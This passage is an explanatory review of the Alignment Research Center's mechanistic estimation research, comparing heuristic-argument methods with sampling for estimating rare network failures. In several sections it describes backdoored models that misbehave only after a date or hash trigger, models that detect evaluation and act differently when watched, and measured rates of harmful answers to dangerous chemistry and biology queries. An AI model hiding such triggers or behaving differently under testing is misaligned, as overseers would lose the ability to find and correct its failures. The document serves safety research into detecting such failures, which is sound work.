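# Have heuristic-argument methods beaten simple baselines?

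## What heuristic arguments are and what they have to beat

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does well on examples. Engineers can read every weight, but they mostly find out what a network does by running it on inputs, recording the outputs and taking averages. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, wants to replace some of this testing with deduction. Its researchers look for algorithms that estimate from the weights how a network will behave, including on inputs that nobody has tried. The reasoning behind such an estimate is called a heuristic argument. It is a structured deduction, short of a proof, that gives a best guess at a quantity and is revised when someone points out structure it missed.

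Heuristic-argument methods have to beat simpler ones, such as running a network on random inputs and averaging the results. That approach is easy and works on any network. ARC's methods are useful to the extent that they give better answers with the same amount of compute, or answers that running the network cannot give with a practical amount of compute.

### Failures that testing misses

Ordinary testing is weakest when failures are too rare to appear in any affordable test. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that reads project descriptions, suggests actions, and must never suggest one that causes large-scale harm. A second program, the catastrophe detector, can recognise such suggestions, but it costs too much to run on everything the assistant produces after release. The developers therefore need to know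 before release how often the assistant would set off the detector. Their standard tool is adversarial training, in which a team searches for inputs that cause the bad behaviour and trains the model until those inputs no longer do. However, users may still find inputs the team missed, attackers may search with more resources than the team had, and a capable model may avoid the behaviour whenever it detects a test.

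In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) illustrated the last of these with a model that works out the current year from the documents it receives. It behaves as its developers want before 2032 and does something completely different from then on. A tester can change the dates on old newspaper articles, but a capable model would probably notice other details that do not fit. In a starker version based on cryptography, the model misbehaves only on an input that a hash function turns into a long string of zeros. Hash functions are quick to compute but very hard to run backwards, so a tester might know exactly what the trigger looks like and still be unable to produce one. In both cases the weights contain the harmful branch, and Hilton hopes that a method that examines them could find it without ever producing the trigger.

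Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems already detect when developers are evaluating them.

A listener at Hilton's talk asked why the failure rate on ordinary inputs should matter if the real worry is unusual ones. Hilton answered that the testers would choose the inputs with the failure in mind. If they can't write a newspaper from 2032 that convinces the model, they can randomize the president's name and other details, and one of the resulting newspapers may convince it. They then need to find only a distribution that contains a trigger, which is easier than finding the trigger itself. Someone still has to estimate the probability of drawing the trigger from that distribution, and that probability may be tiny.

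### What sampling costs

Suppose a network's output has mean μ and variance σ² over random inputs. Run it on N independent random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error of that average is

σ²/N.

Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many runs. Sampling is a strong baseline because the formula does not include the network's size or complexity, and the accuracy does not depend on anyone understanding the network. For a tolerance ε, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take N = 1/ε² runs, which gives a squared error of order ε² when the variance is around 1. One run through a network with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers takes about n² operations, so the whole estimate takes about n²/ε². They compare this with the number of operations used by their own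 method, cumulant propagation, which estimates summary statistics for each layer from those of the layer before.

The same law makes sampling much less useful for rare events. Suppose the output is 1 when the event happens, with probability p, and 0 otherwise. The variance is p(1 − p), which is almost exactly p when p is small, so the typical error as a fraction of p is about 1/√(pN). For a one-in-a-million event, a million runs produce one hit on average and no hits 37% of the time. Estimating the probability to within about 10% takes a hundred million runs. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concluded in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan that a million runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is not much above one in a million. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls sampling "essentially useless" for probabilities well below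 1/N.

Squared error can also make a useless method look good here. Answering "zero" without running anything gives a squared error of p², which is 10⁻¹² for a one-in-a-million event. An estimate from a million random runs has the same squared error on average. A fair comparison on rare events therefore has to measure error relative to the size of the probability.

### Estimates that start from a reason

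Heuristic arguments come from mathematics, where people have long made confident guesses about statements they cannot prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, as its main example. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If whether x is prime is independent of whether x + 2 is prime, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs. Multiplying the two probabilities relies on the presumption of independence, which means treating two events as unrelated when there is no information about how they are related, and revising the estimate if a connection turns up.

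For twin primes, the known connections raise the estimate by about 30%. But the same reasoning predicts just as many prime pairs of the form x and x + 1, when 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. This error can't be detected from the first calculation alone, so the accuracy of a heuristic argument depends on which connections people have noticed.

Christiano and his co-authors wanted a program, called a heuristic estimator, that would take in a quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which returns nothing until it receives a valid proof, a heuristic estimator would always give an answer. They listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, but knew of no estimator that had all six. They also expected that adding a valid argument would sometimes make an estimate worse. There was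 little earlier work to build on. In his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman found many heuristic arguments in number theory and computer science but few attempts to formalise the rules behind them.

A network is a long chain of arithmetic, so we can apply the same reasoning to it step by step. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a small example, the logical circuit "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" with random bits as inputs. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so the presumption of independence gives 1/16 for the whole circuit. The right answer is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both brackets. A note recording this overlap is what ARC calls an explanation, a formal description of structure that a program uses to correct its estimate. For a real network, the explanation might be as large as the network itself and just as unreadable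 to people. ARC accepts this because only the estimating program has to use the explanation.

The program produces a mechanistic estimate, which it derives from a network's weights and structure. ARC has called such estimates "mechanistic" since 2025, where the 2022 paper used "heuristic". Sampling, by contrast, relies on the inference that a pattern has some reason behind it, without finding that reason. Suppose a crude argument suggests that a network's average output is zero, but the network returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. Without a further explanation, a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because it counts only those hundred cases and doesn't extend the pattern to the rest. If the network always returns 1, the sampling estimate is right and the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong until someone supplies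 the explanation. ARC accepts this drawback because it believes that a short explanation would exist.

The gain, when the structure is known, can be enormous. ARC's own illustration supposes that a catastrophe happens only if three separate conditions all hold, that each holds with probability one in a million, and that knowledge of the network's internals shows them to be independent. The probability of catastrophe is then

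10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Brute-force sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to expect a single catastrophe. If the structure is known, a million runs for each condition are enough, or about three million in total, and understanding the individual conditions might reduce that further. These counts yield only about one expected hit, and a precise estimate would take perhaps a hundred times more runs in either case.

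The estimate depends entirely on the independence claim. If some hidden connection raised the true probability to 10⁻¹⁰, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a hundred million, which is more dangerous in a safety estimate than being too high. Three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the error.

The example also shows why it helps to distinguish three easily confused properties of a method: whether it uses the network's weights, whether it avoids sampling, and whether it works on trained networks. The calculation is white-box because it uses the network's internals, but it still takes three million samples. Trained networks are a separate test because most of a network's structure comes from training, so a method can do well on random weights just because there is so little structure to miss.

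### The matching sampling principle

ARC's present standard of success is a conjecture that it calls the matching sampling principle. To state it, let a network with weights θ take two random inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x. Write T for the time that one run takes, μ(c) for the average output over random x when c is fixed, and V(c) for the variance of the output over x. An estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π, the context and a tolerance ε. The principle asserts that every architecture (the layout of a network, apart from its weights) has an estimator G such that, for every choice of θ, there is an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ for which the following hold at every ε > 0:

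1. G runs in time O(T/ε²).
2. E[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² · E[V(c)], where both averages are over random c.
3. G is mechanistic.

For example, with ε = 0.01, the estimator may take as long as 10,000 runs of the network, up to a constant factor, and its average squared error must be no larger than that of an estimate from 10,000 random samples.

The context c prevents an "explanation" from satisfying the conditions by simply containing the answer. That was possible in ARC's first draft, which had only one fixed question, the network's average output. In the final version, the explanation is fixed before the question is chosen at random, and there can be far too many possible questions for a table of answers to fit in the permitted length. The bound holds on average over questions, not for every question, because a context could encode an arbitrary computer program, and no explanation written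 beforehand could describe the structure of every such program.

Ordinary sampling already meets the first two conditions, so the conjecture's novelty depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. ARC's rough test is whether an algorithm avoids random sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 Alignment Research Center post that gives its author's views rather than the organisation's, offers a stricter working rule: never assume that behaviour you have not seen resembles behaviour you have. The rule permits random choices about what to examine, so long as the estimator does not generalise from them without a reason. Hilton says that few borderline cases remain inside ARC, though he grants that outsiders cannot yet apply the definition. For now, outsiders can check an estimator's error and running time but must rely on ARC to judge whether it is mechanistic.

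ARC reasons that a deductive method should keep up with sampling because a gap between estimate and truth that is too large for chance must have a cause. Suppose a naive argument gives a 50% chance that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1, but the true rate is 49%. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the gap. If shared inputs create correlations inside the circuit, the explanation can include them. If only the first 10 bits matter, the explanation can include that fact, and the estimator can then try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. With time for only 512 combinations, it would do only slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, the principle is only that a deductive method can match sampling.

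Matching sampling would not be enough for rare events. When an event has probability below ε², the answer "zero" already satisfies the error bound, by the arithmetic given earlier. ARC is counting on an estimator good enough to match sampling everywhere to far outperform it on networks with a lot of structure, especially trained ones. The principle does not imply this, and it does not provide a way to find the explanation, which ARC addresses in a separate version for trained networks.

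### Two uses and their baselines

ARC has had two applications in mind, each with different baselines. The first, low-probability estimation, is the engineering assistant's problem of estimating the chance of a precisely defined event, given a network and a distribution of inputs, when the event is too rare to show up in a sample of practical size. The simplest baseline is naive sampling, which is weak for the reasons above. Importance sampling is much stronger. It draws more inputs from the regions where the event is likely, then multiplies each result by the ratio of the input's original probability to its new one, which removes the bias. Choosing those regions takes skill. If they cover only a small fraction of the ways the event can happen, a few results carry huge weights and the estimate becomes erratic.

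Importance sampling often uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Gradients depend on the weights, so Hilton describes the line between white-box and black-box methods as somewhat arbitrary. He also says that the strongest forms of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) conjecture require white-box methods to beat any sampling method, including importance sampling. In its essay on tail risk, ARC conceded that its experiments had not yet beaten such baselines.

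Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to determine whether a network gave its usual output on a particular input for the usual reason. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show. In its training data, a diamond appears on screen because it is in the vault. On a new input, the diamond appears again, but perhaps because a thief has put a fake in its place. If so, the explanation of the normal case, in which light reflects off a stable object, no longer applies, and the detector should flag the input.

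Xu gave the example of a model that behaves well until day 50. Any explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the step "the test for day 50 always comes out negative". On day 50 that step fails, so the detector can flag the model before anyone knows what it will do. The same method could flag a harmless model the first time the year 2024 appears in its input, and Xu accepted that such false alarms are a real difficulty.

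The baselines are ordinary anomaly detectors and probes, neither of which requires a theory of explanation. An anomaly detector measures how far something is from typical. For example, a factory might reject any widget that is several standard deviations from the mean on two or more measurements. Applied to a network, a detector can look at the inputs or at the activations, which are the network's intermediate values. A probe is a small classifier trained on those activations to tell one kind of case from another. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expected that "simply training a distinguisher should work" for its own toy versions of the diamond problem, so success on them would show that a heuristic method works, but not that it is needed. ARC's cleaner proposal was backdoor detection, in which someone trains a network to misbehave on inputs with a hidden trigger and the detector has to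 recognise those inputs when they arrive.

### From latent knowledge to sampling

The anomaly problem came before heuristic arguments. In 2021 ARC posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it has worked out, such as whether the diamond is really there, when the people training it can check only what the cameras show. During 2022 ARC's researchers settled on separating normal from abnormal reasons. They needed a definition of a reason to do that, and the paper on the presumption of independence was their attempt to lay the groundwork for one.

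By 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was also working on rare failures, partly because success is easier to judge there. A probability is a well-defined number, whereas a network may represent an informal idea like "the diamond is still in the vault" in many ways. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* summarises the group's first empirical paper, which compared methods for estimating such probabilities in small language models.

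The matching sampling principle followed in 2025. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) admits that it previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough, and outperforming sampling gave it one. Anomaly detection has since become an optional part of the plan. According to the 2026 overview, nobody had managed to turn it into a well-defined conjecture, and most of the current effort goes into understanding why models perform well. Christiano now describes the programme as two bets: that good explanations of network behaviour exist, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding them is tractable, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

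## Rare outputs of small language models: the 2024 experiment

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), ARC's first empirical paper, tested ARC's ideas on small trained language models. It compared four ways of estimating how often a model gives a particular rare output, all with far too little computing time for ordinary sampling to work. Two forms of importance sampling did best, ahead of a method based on the presumption of independence. Parulekar and Liu, who work outside ARC, later scored three of the methods differently on the same models and got the opposite order (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026).

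### The task and the scoring

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. In this experiment the model always output the token with the highest logit, so the only randomness was in the input. The stand-in for a catastrophe was one chosen token coming out on top. For a random input x and a target token t, each method had to estimate

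Pr[M(x) = t],

where M(x) is the model's output. A developer worried about one bad token could simply block it with a filter, as ARC acknowledges. The task suits an experiment because researchers can find the right answer by brute force.

The models were transformers, the standard design for language models, with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal digits, English words, Python code ending in a colon, and capital letters after the words "He screamed". In all eight, the token at each position was independent of the others. This made the inputs easy to sample and reweight, but the text was mostly gibberish.

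To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counted the outputs. They chose 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had a budget equivalent to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With that budget, naive sampling would produce an average of 0.66 hits for the most common targets and 0.00007 for the rarest, so its estimate is usually zero. Even the brute-force count is imprecise for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu point out that a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in it, giving a standard error of 48%.

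Squared error would have rewarded an answer of zero, so Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

r − ln r − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate is right and depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, so a tenfold underestimate gives the same loss for a rare token as for a very rare one, as does a tenfold overestimate. The loss is larger for underestimates. It is 6.7 when the estimate is ten times too low and 1.4 when it is ten times too high. At a factor of a thousand, the losses are 992 and 5.9.

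An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the importance samplers often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, replacing each estimate x with axᶜ + b. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss, using cross-validation so that a token's own true probability didn't affect its adjustment. This turned naive sampling into a constant guess, since nearly all its estimates were zero. It also largely corrected estimates that were too high or too low by a constant factor. The scores therefore mostly measured how well each method distinguished rarer tokens from less rare ones. Nobody could make this adjustment in real use, because it requires true probabilities for similar events.

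### Two ways to search for the inputs

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution q instead of the original p, and reweights the results:

Pr[M(x) = t] = average over x from q of (p(x)/q(x)) × [1 if M(x) = t, otherwise 0].

If 1% of the inputs drawn from q produce the target, and each of those inputs is 100,000 times more likely under q than under p, the estimated probability of the target under p is 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷. In 65,536 runs, sampling from q would average about 655 hits, while naive sampling would average about 0.007.

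Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent and changes only the probability of each token. At each position, it uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's logit on average. It then multiplies the token's original probability by exp(s/T), where s is that estimate and T is a temperature constant, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The average is over inputs from the new distribution, so the method has to find a distribution consistent with the scores computed from it. ITGIS does badly when tokens matter only in combination. For example, if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, no single token raises the logit on average.

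Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead. Its new distribution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T),

where M_t(x) is the target's logit. The positions are no longer independent, so there is no simple way to draw inputs from q directly. MHIS uses a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current input. At each step, it picks a position at random, uses the gradient to favour replacement tokens that should raise the target's logit, and draws one. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that break a model's safety training.

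### Two ways to extrapolate from activations

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a probability distribution to the internal values or the logits, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model outputs the target. Unlike both importance samplers, it doesn't have to find at least one input that produces the target.

The simple version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), measures the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit on each input and fits a bell curve to the gaps. If the gap averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, it has to be five standard deviations above its average for the target to have the highest logit. The bell curve gives this a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula for the tail. In his talk, Hilton said a bell curve fitted to the bulk of the logits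 had not captured their tails well.

ARC's main entry was Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs. For each, record the vector of activations just before the final linear step that produces the logits.
2. Change coordinates so that the components of these vectors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a step called whitening.
3. In the new coordinates, find the shortest vector that makes the model output the target.
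4. Split each recorded vector into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, including those from different inputs, and return the fraction of the n² combinations that produce the target.

With n = 65,536, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, the same as the number of runs in the brute-force count. Sorting makes it possible to count the successful combinations without checking each one. QLD can give a positive estimate even when none of its inputs produced the target, because it can combine a favourable a from one input with a favourable b from another.

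The last step relies on the presumption of independence. Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but they can still be related in other ways. If extreme values of a and b tend to occur together, or tend to exclude each other, the count will be wrong.

### How ARC reads the ranking

Both importance samplers beat QLD, QLD beat GLD, and GLD was barely better than the constant guess that stood in for naive sampling. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center says this is because larger models are harder to approximate with a linear function and more sensitive to combinations of tokens. The scores varied a lot between input distributions.

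ITGIS, MHIS and QLD are white-box methods: the first two use gradients, and QLD uses activations. GLD uses only the logits. All four run the model on sampled inputs, so none makes a purely mechanistic estimate. The importance samplers' lead over naive sampling shows that gradients help in choosing which inputs to sample, but it is not evidence for replacing sampling with deduction. QLD's smaller lead is more relevant to heuristic arguments, because QLD relies solely on an independence assumption to extrapolate beyond the inputs it ran. However, QLD does not account for how the earlier layers produce the activations. When a listener questioned the white-box label, Hilton said that the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of the intermediate layers.

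David Matolcsi, who contributed to the theory behind the project, was asked by a reader about the Low Probability Estimation paper and called it a negative result for ARC's agenda, though not a conclusive one. ARC does not dispute the ranking, and in October 2025 Hilton still described the black-box methods, meaning the importance samplers, as "in the lead". By then ARC had moved on to random networks.

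ARC expects the ranking of the methods to change when the triggering inputs are too hard to find. Its example is a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. An importance sampler could not find an input that produces a chosen hash, so it would estimate the probability of that output as zero. Someone who treats the hash as random can estimate it as 2⁻²⁵⁶. This argument is easy because it assumes that the function has no relevant structure. An estimator for a model with a hidden trigger would have to find the structure that such a model does have.

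ARC also prefers activation extrapolation because of how it could be used in training. If an estimate changes smoothly with the weights, developers can adjust the weights to lower it. Doing this with importance sampling amounts to ordinary adversarial training. Doing it with an activation model could lower the probability of a failure without anyone finding an input that causes it.

The samplers in this comparison were also fairly simple. ARC says more advanced ones, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better, and that it didn't try them because it was more excited about activation extrapolation. So the 2024 ranking may understate what sampling could do with the same budget.

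### A different score, a different winner

Parulekar and Liu objected to adjusting the estimates before scoring, because the adjustment uses the probabilities that a method is supposed to estimate. They scored the raw estimates instead, with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. They also fixed a bug in ARC's public QLD program, which had rejected some valid solutions when searching for the shortest vector in step 3. The fix improved QLD's results.

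The researchers added a method of their own, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which also works on the activations before the final linear step. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to 65,536 sampled activations and starts with 2,000 of them. In each round, it keeps roughly the 40% that come closest to producing the target, copies them to get back to 2,000, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the cutoff for that round. Repeating this expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. An event with probability 10⁻⁷ takes about 18 rounds, since 0.4¹⁸ is about 7 × 10⁻⁸.

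The table gives average losses (lower is better) over the eight input distributions. The balanced score penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, while the cautious score penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates.

| Score and model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| Balanced, 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
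| Balanced, 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| Cautious, 1 layer | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Cautious, 2 layers | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Cautious, 4 layers | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

QLD beat both importance samplers in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution on the balanced score, and in all 24 on the cautious one. This result depends heavily on how much each score penalizes an estimate of zero. For an event with probability 10⁻⁷, an estimate of zero gets a loss of about 330 on the balanced score and about 300,000 on the cautious one, while an estimate a thousand times too high gets 59 and 5.9. Parulekar and Liu found that the importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest targets, and that the samplers' losses fell steeply when they changed the loss to penalize zeros less.

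QLD's raw estimates were not good either. On the one-layer model, its cautious score was between 3.8 and 6.2 for seven of the eight distributions, which is the score that estimates about 120 to 1,300 times too high would receive. In 2024 the adjustment before scoring would have removed much of this kind of error. QLD therefore won the second comparison mainly because it gave a positive number where the samplers gave zero. That has some value in a safety test, where a zero may be mistaken for safety, but a number hundreds of times too high would cause many false alarms.

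The retest also gives ARC's prediction some support. ARC expected search to fail on cases like hash functions, and here it often failed on ordinary small transformers, simply because the targets were rare. But the samplers were fairly basic and had a small budget, and nobody has run stronger samplers on this benchmark.

GA-AMLS had the best balanced score on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model, but it took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target and 3 to 7 times as long as the importance samplers. Once the shared sample of activations was ready, QLD needed far less computing than the other three methods, so extra computing does not explain why it beat the importance samplers.

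The accuracy of GA-AMLS also depends on assumptions about the tail that are hard to check when the true probability is unknown. By default, it treats the whitened coordinates as independent and gives each a heavy tail. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 hexadecimal targets on the two-layer model and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. There was one with the default tail, 11 with a bell curve, and none with a heavy tail that let extreme values in different coordinates occur together. The sample is small, but underestimating the probability of a rare output is the dangerous kind of error.

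### Rare behaviour in larger models

Later researchers studied harmful answers from larger models rather than single tokens from toy ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict the worst failure in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They use each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. A query that fails to produce dangerous instructions on one try may still have a small positive p.

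The researchers convert each query's p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ should fall roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten scores and extend it. From a test of 1,000 queries, they can then estimate the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed, and use it to forecast the worst query in a deployment of 100,000.

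Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with queries about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In forecasts for the worst query, their method's average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. Their method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. As with GLD, a curve fitted to typical cases predicted extreme ones poorly.

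This method extrapolates from the pattern in the test without examining the weights, which is the kind of inference that a mechanistic estimate is supposed to avoid. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query between test and deployment, so their results provide little evidence about a model that behaves well only until 2032. Their deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than their tests, because they needed to measure the true risk to check the forecasts.

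Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to models with up to billions of parameters. They kept the query fixed and let the model's answer vary, the reverse of Wu and Hilton's setting. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful queries. When the model's responses were randomly sampled 10,000 times per query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful response.

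To estimate how likely a model is to give harmful answers, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of it. They average the model's activations over safe examples and over unsafe ones, and add a multiple of the difference between the two averages while the model is generating text. The copy gives harmful answers more often, so they reweight its answers to match the original model. The estimates match naive sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. Since their reference values come from 10,000 samples per query, the comparison can't confirm accuracy for much rarer events. Like ITGIS and MHIS, the method uses the network's internals to choose what to sample and doesn't try to deduce the probability.

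Two other methods work on the text as the model generates it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a Markov chain to explore whole responses from a distribution tilted towards the rare event. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) adapts a technique from physical simulation. It samples from the original model and needs no unsafe copy, but during generation it gives more of the samples to partial responses that look likely to lead to the event.

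None of these methods makes a mechanistic estimate. The closest work Parulekar and Liu cite is by Wilson Wu and colleagues, whose cumulant propagation method estimates the probabilities of rare events without samples, but only in random networks.

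## Random problems where ARC reports beating sampling

After the 2024 comparison, ARC built estimators that match or beat sampling without using any samples, but only on problems whose defining numbers are random. The estimator receives those numbers, such as the weights of a particular network, and ARC scores it by its average squared error over many random draws of them.

The Alignment Research Center compares this work to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network has random weights before training, so a method for trained networks could start from an estimate for the random network and update it after each training step. The random case is also simpler, because the estimator doesn't need to be given an explanation.

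### Intersections of random half-spaces

The first problem that the Alignment Research Center solved under its new standard is to estimate the probability that a random vector x in n-dimensional space lies in all of k random half-spaces. Each half-space is one side of a flat boundary through the origin. It is defined by a unit vector v and contains every x whose dot product with v is at least zero. The probability is therefore how often all k neurons of a one-layer network are active at once. Sampling tries 1/ε² random vectors and computes k dot products for each, which takes about kn/ε² operations.

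The presumption of independence gives 1/2ᵏ, because x has an even chance of lying in each half-space. But half-spaces that face in similar directions overlap more than this assumes. For two half-spaces whose vectors have dot product ρ, the exact probability is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

There is no such simple formula for many half-spaces, so ARC's algorithm adds them one at a time. Let hₜ(x) be 1 if x lies in the t-th half-space and 0 otherwise. The product h₁h₂…hₖ is 1 only when x lies in all of them, and the algorithm approximates this product with a polynomial:

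1. Start with the constant polynomial 1.
2. Multiply the current polynomial by the next hₜ. The result is no longer a polynomial, so replace it with the polynomial of degree at most d that has the smallest average squared difference from it.
3. After the last half-space, return the exact average of the final polynomial.

The calculation is short for two half-spaces and d = 1. Only the direction of x matters, so we can give x independent standard normal coordinates and write z₁ for its dot product with v₁. The best linear approximation to h₁ is 1/2 + z₁/√(2π). Multiplying this by h₂ and averaging over x gives 1/4 + ρ/(2π). For ρ = 0.1, this estimate is 0.26592, the exact answer is 0.26594, and the presumption of independence gives 0.25.

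A low degree is enough because, when n is large, two random directions in n dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a dot product of about 1/√n. Higher-degree corrections involve higher powers of these small numbers. ARC sets the degree d to the largest whole number for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². To compete with 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions, for example, it uses polynomials of degree 2.

Making the algorithm fast enough was harder. The polynomial can have roughly 1/ε² coefficients, and to match sampling's speed, the algorithm can use only about n operations per coefficient for each half-space. The obvious approach, treating step 2 as a linear regression, is too slow because it multiplies the coefficients by a matrix with 1/ε² rows and columns. In the example above, that takes 100 million operations per half-space, and the limit is one million.

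ARC got around this by building the polynomials from Hermite polynomials instead of ordinary powers. The first few are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. When z is standard normal, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero, so the best approximation of degree d is the full expansion with the higher terms removed and the other coefficients unchanged. With ordinary powers, removing a z² term changes the best constant, because z² has an average of 1. Using the Hermite basis, ARC found an algorithm that takes on the order of k(log 1/ε)²/ε² operations. This grows more slowly than the number of operations sampling needs, unless the tolerance ε is so small that 1/ε is above about 2 to the power √n.

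The solution depends on the half-spaces facing in all directions equally. ARC believes it can handle one family of distributions that favour a particular direction, but it has no general solution for vectors drawn from an arbitrary normal distribution or for half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm.

### Random formulas and permanents

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other averages of the form

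F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(cₖ, x),

where the c's are random and known and the average is over x. In one example, each c is a clause such as "x₁ or not x₄ or x₇", and the average is the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy every clause. A random assignment satisfies a clause on three different variables with probability 7/8, so the presumption of independence gives (7/8)ᵏ. The estimator has to correct this for clauses that share variables.

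The method again multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the running product after each step. ARC's contribution is a general rule for what to keep. Let g be the product so far and f the product of the remaining factors. The final answer depends on g only through the average of f times g. The distribution of f is known in advance, so ARC can work out which components of g usually affect that average most and discard the rest. The components it keeps are the leading eigenfunctions of a matrix-like object that describes how f varies. ARC has calculated these quickly only for highly symmetric problems.

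ARC reports that its methods roughly match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on half-spaces and random formulas. The methods are further behind on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones. The permanent of an n-by-n matrix is the sum of the products from all n! ways to choose n entries with no two in the same row or column. ARC released these results as internal notes because it was unsure when it would write a paper, and the post includes no measured comparisons.

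The permanent also shows that a win over sampling can mean little, since an answer that ignores the matrix's entries can win by a wide margin. In 2025 ARC listed permanents of random matrices with entries of 1 and −1 among the problems it had solved. In 2026 it called that case trivial, because the products summed in the permanent are uncorrelated with one another. They mostly cancel, so for an n-by-n matrix their average has a typical squared size of only 1/n!. For a 20-by-20 matrix, answering "zero" gives a squared error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, while averaging a million randomly chosen products gives about 10⁻⁶.

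ARC's main result, on neural networks, does not have this weakness. In wide random networks of the kind ARC tested, answering "zero" is about as accurate as a single sample when there are two hidden layers, and less accurate when there are more layers.

### Estimating a network layer by layer

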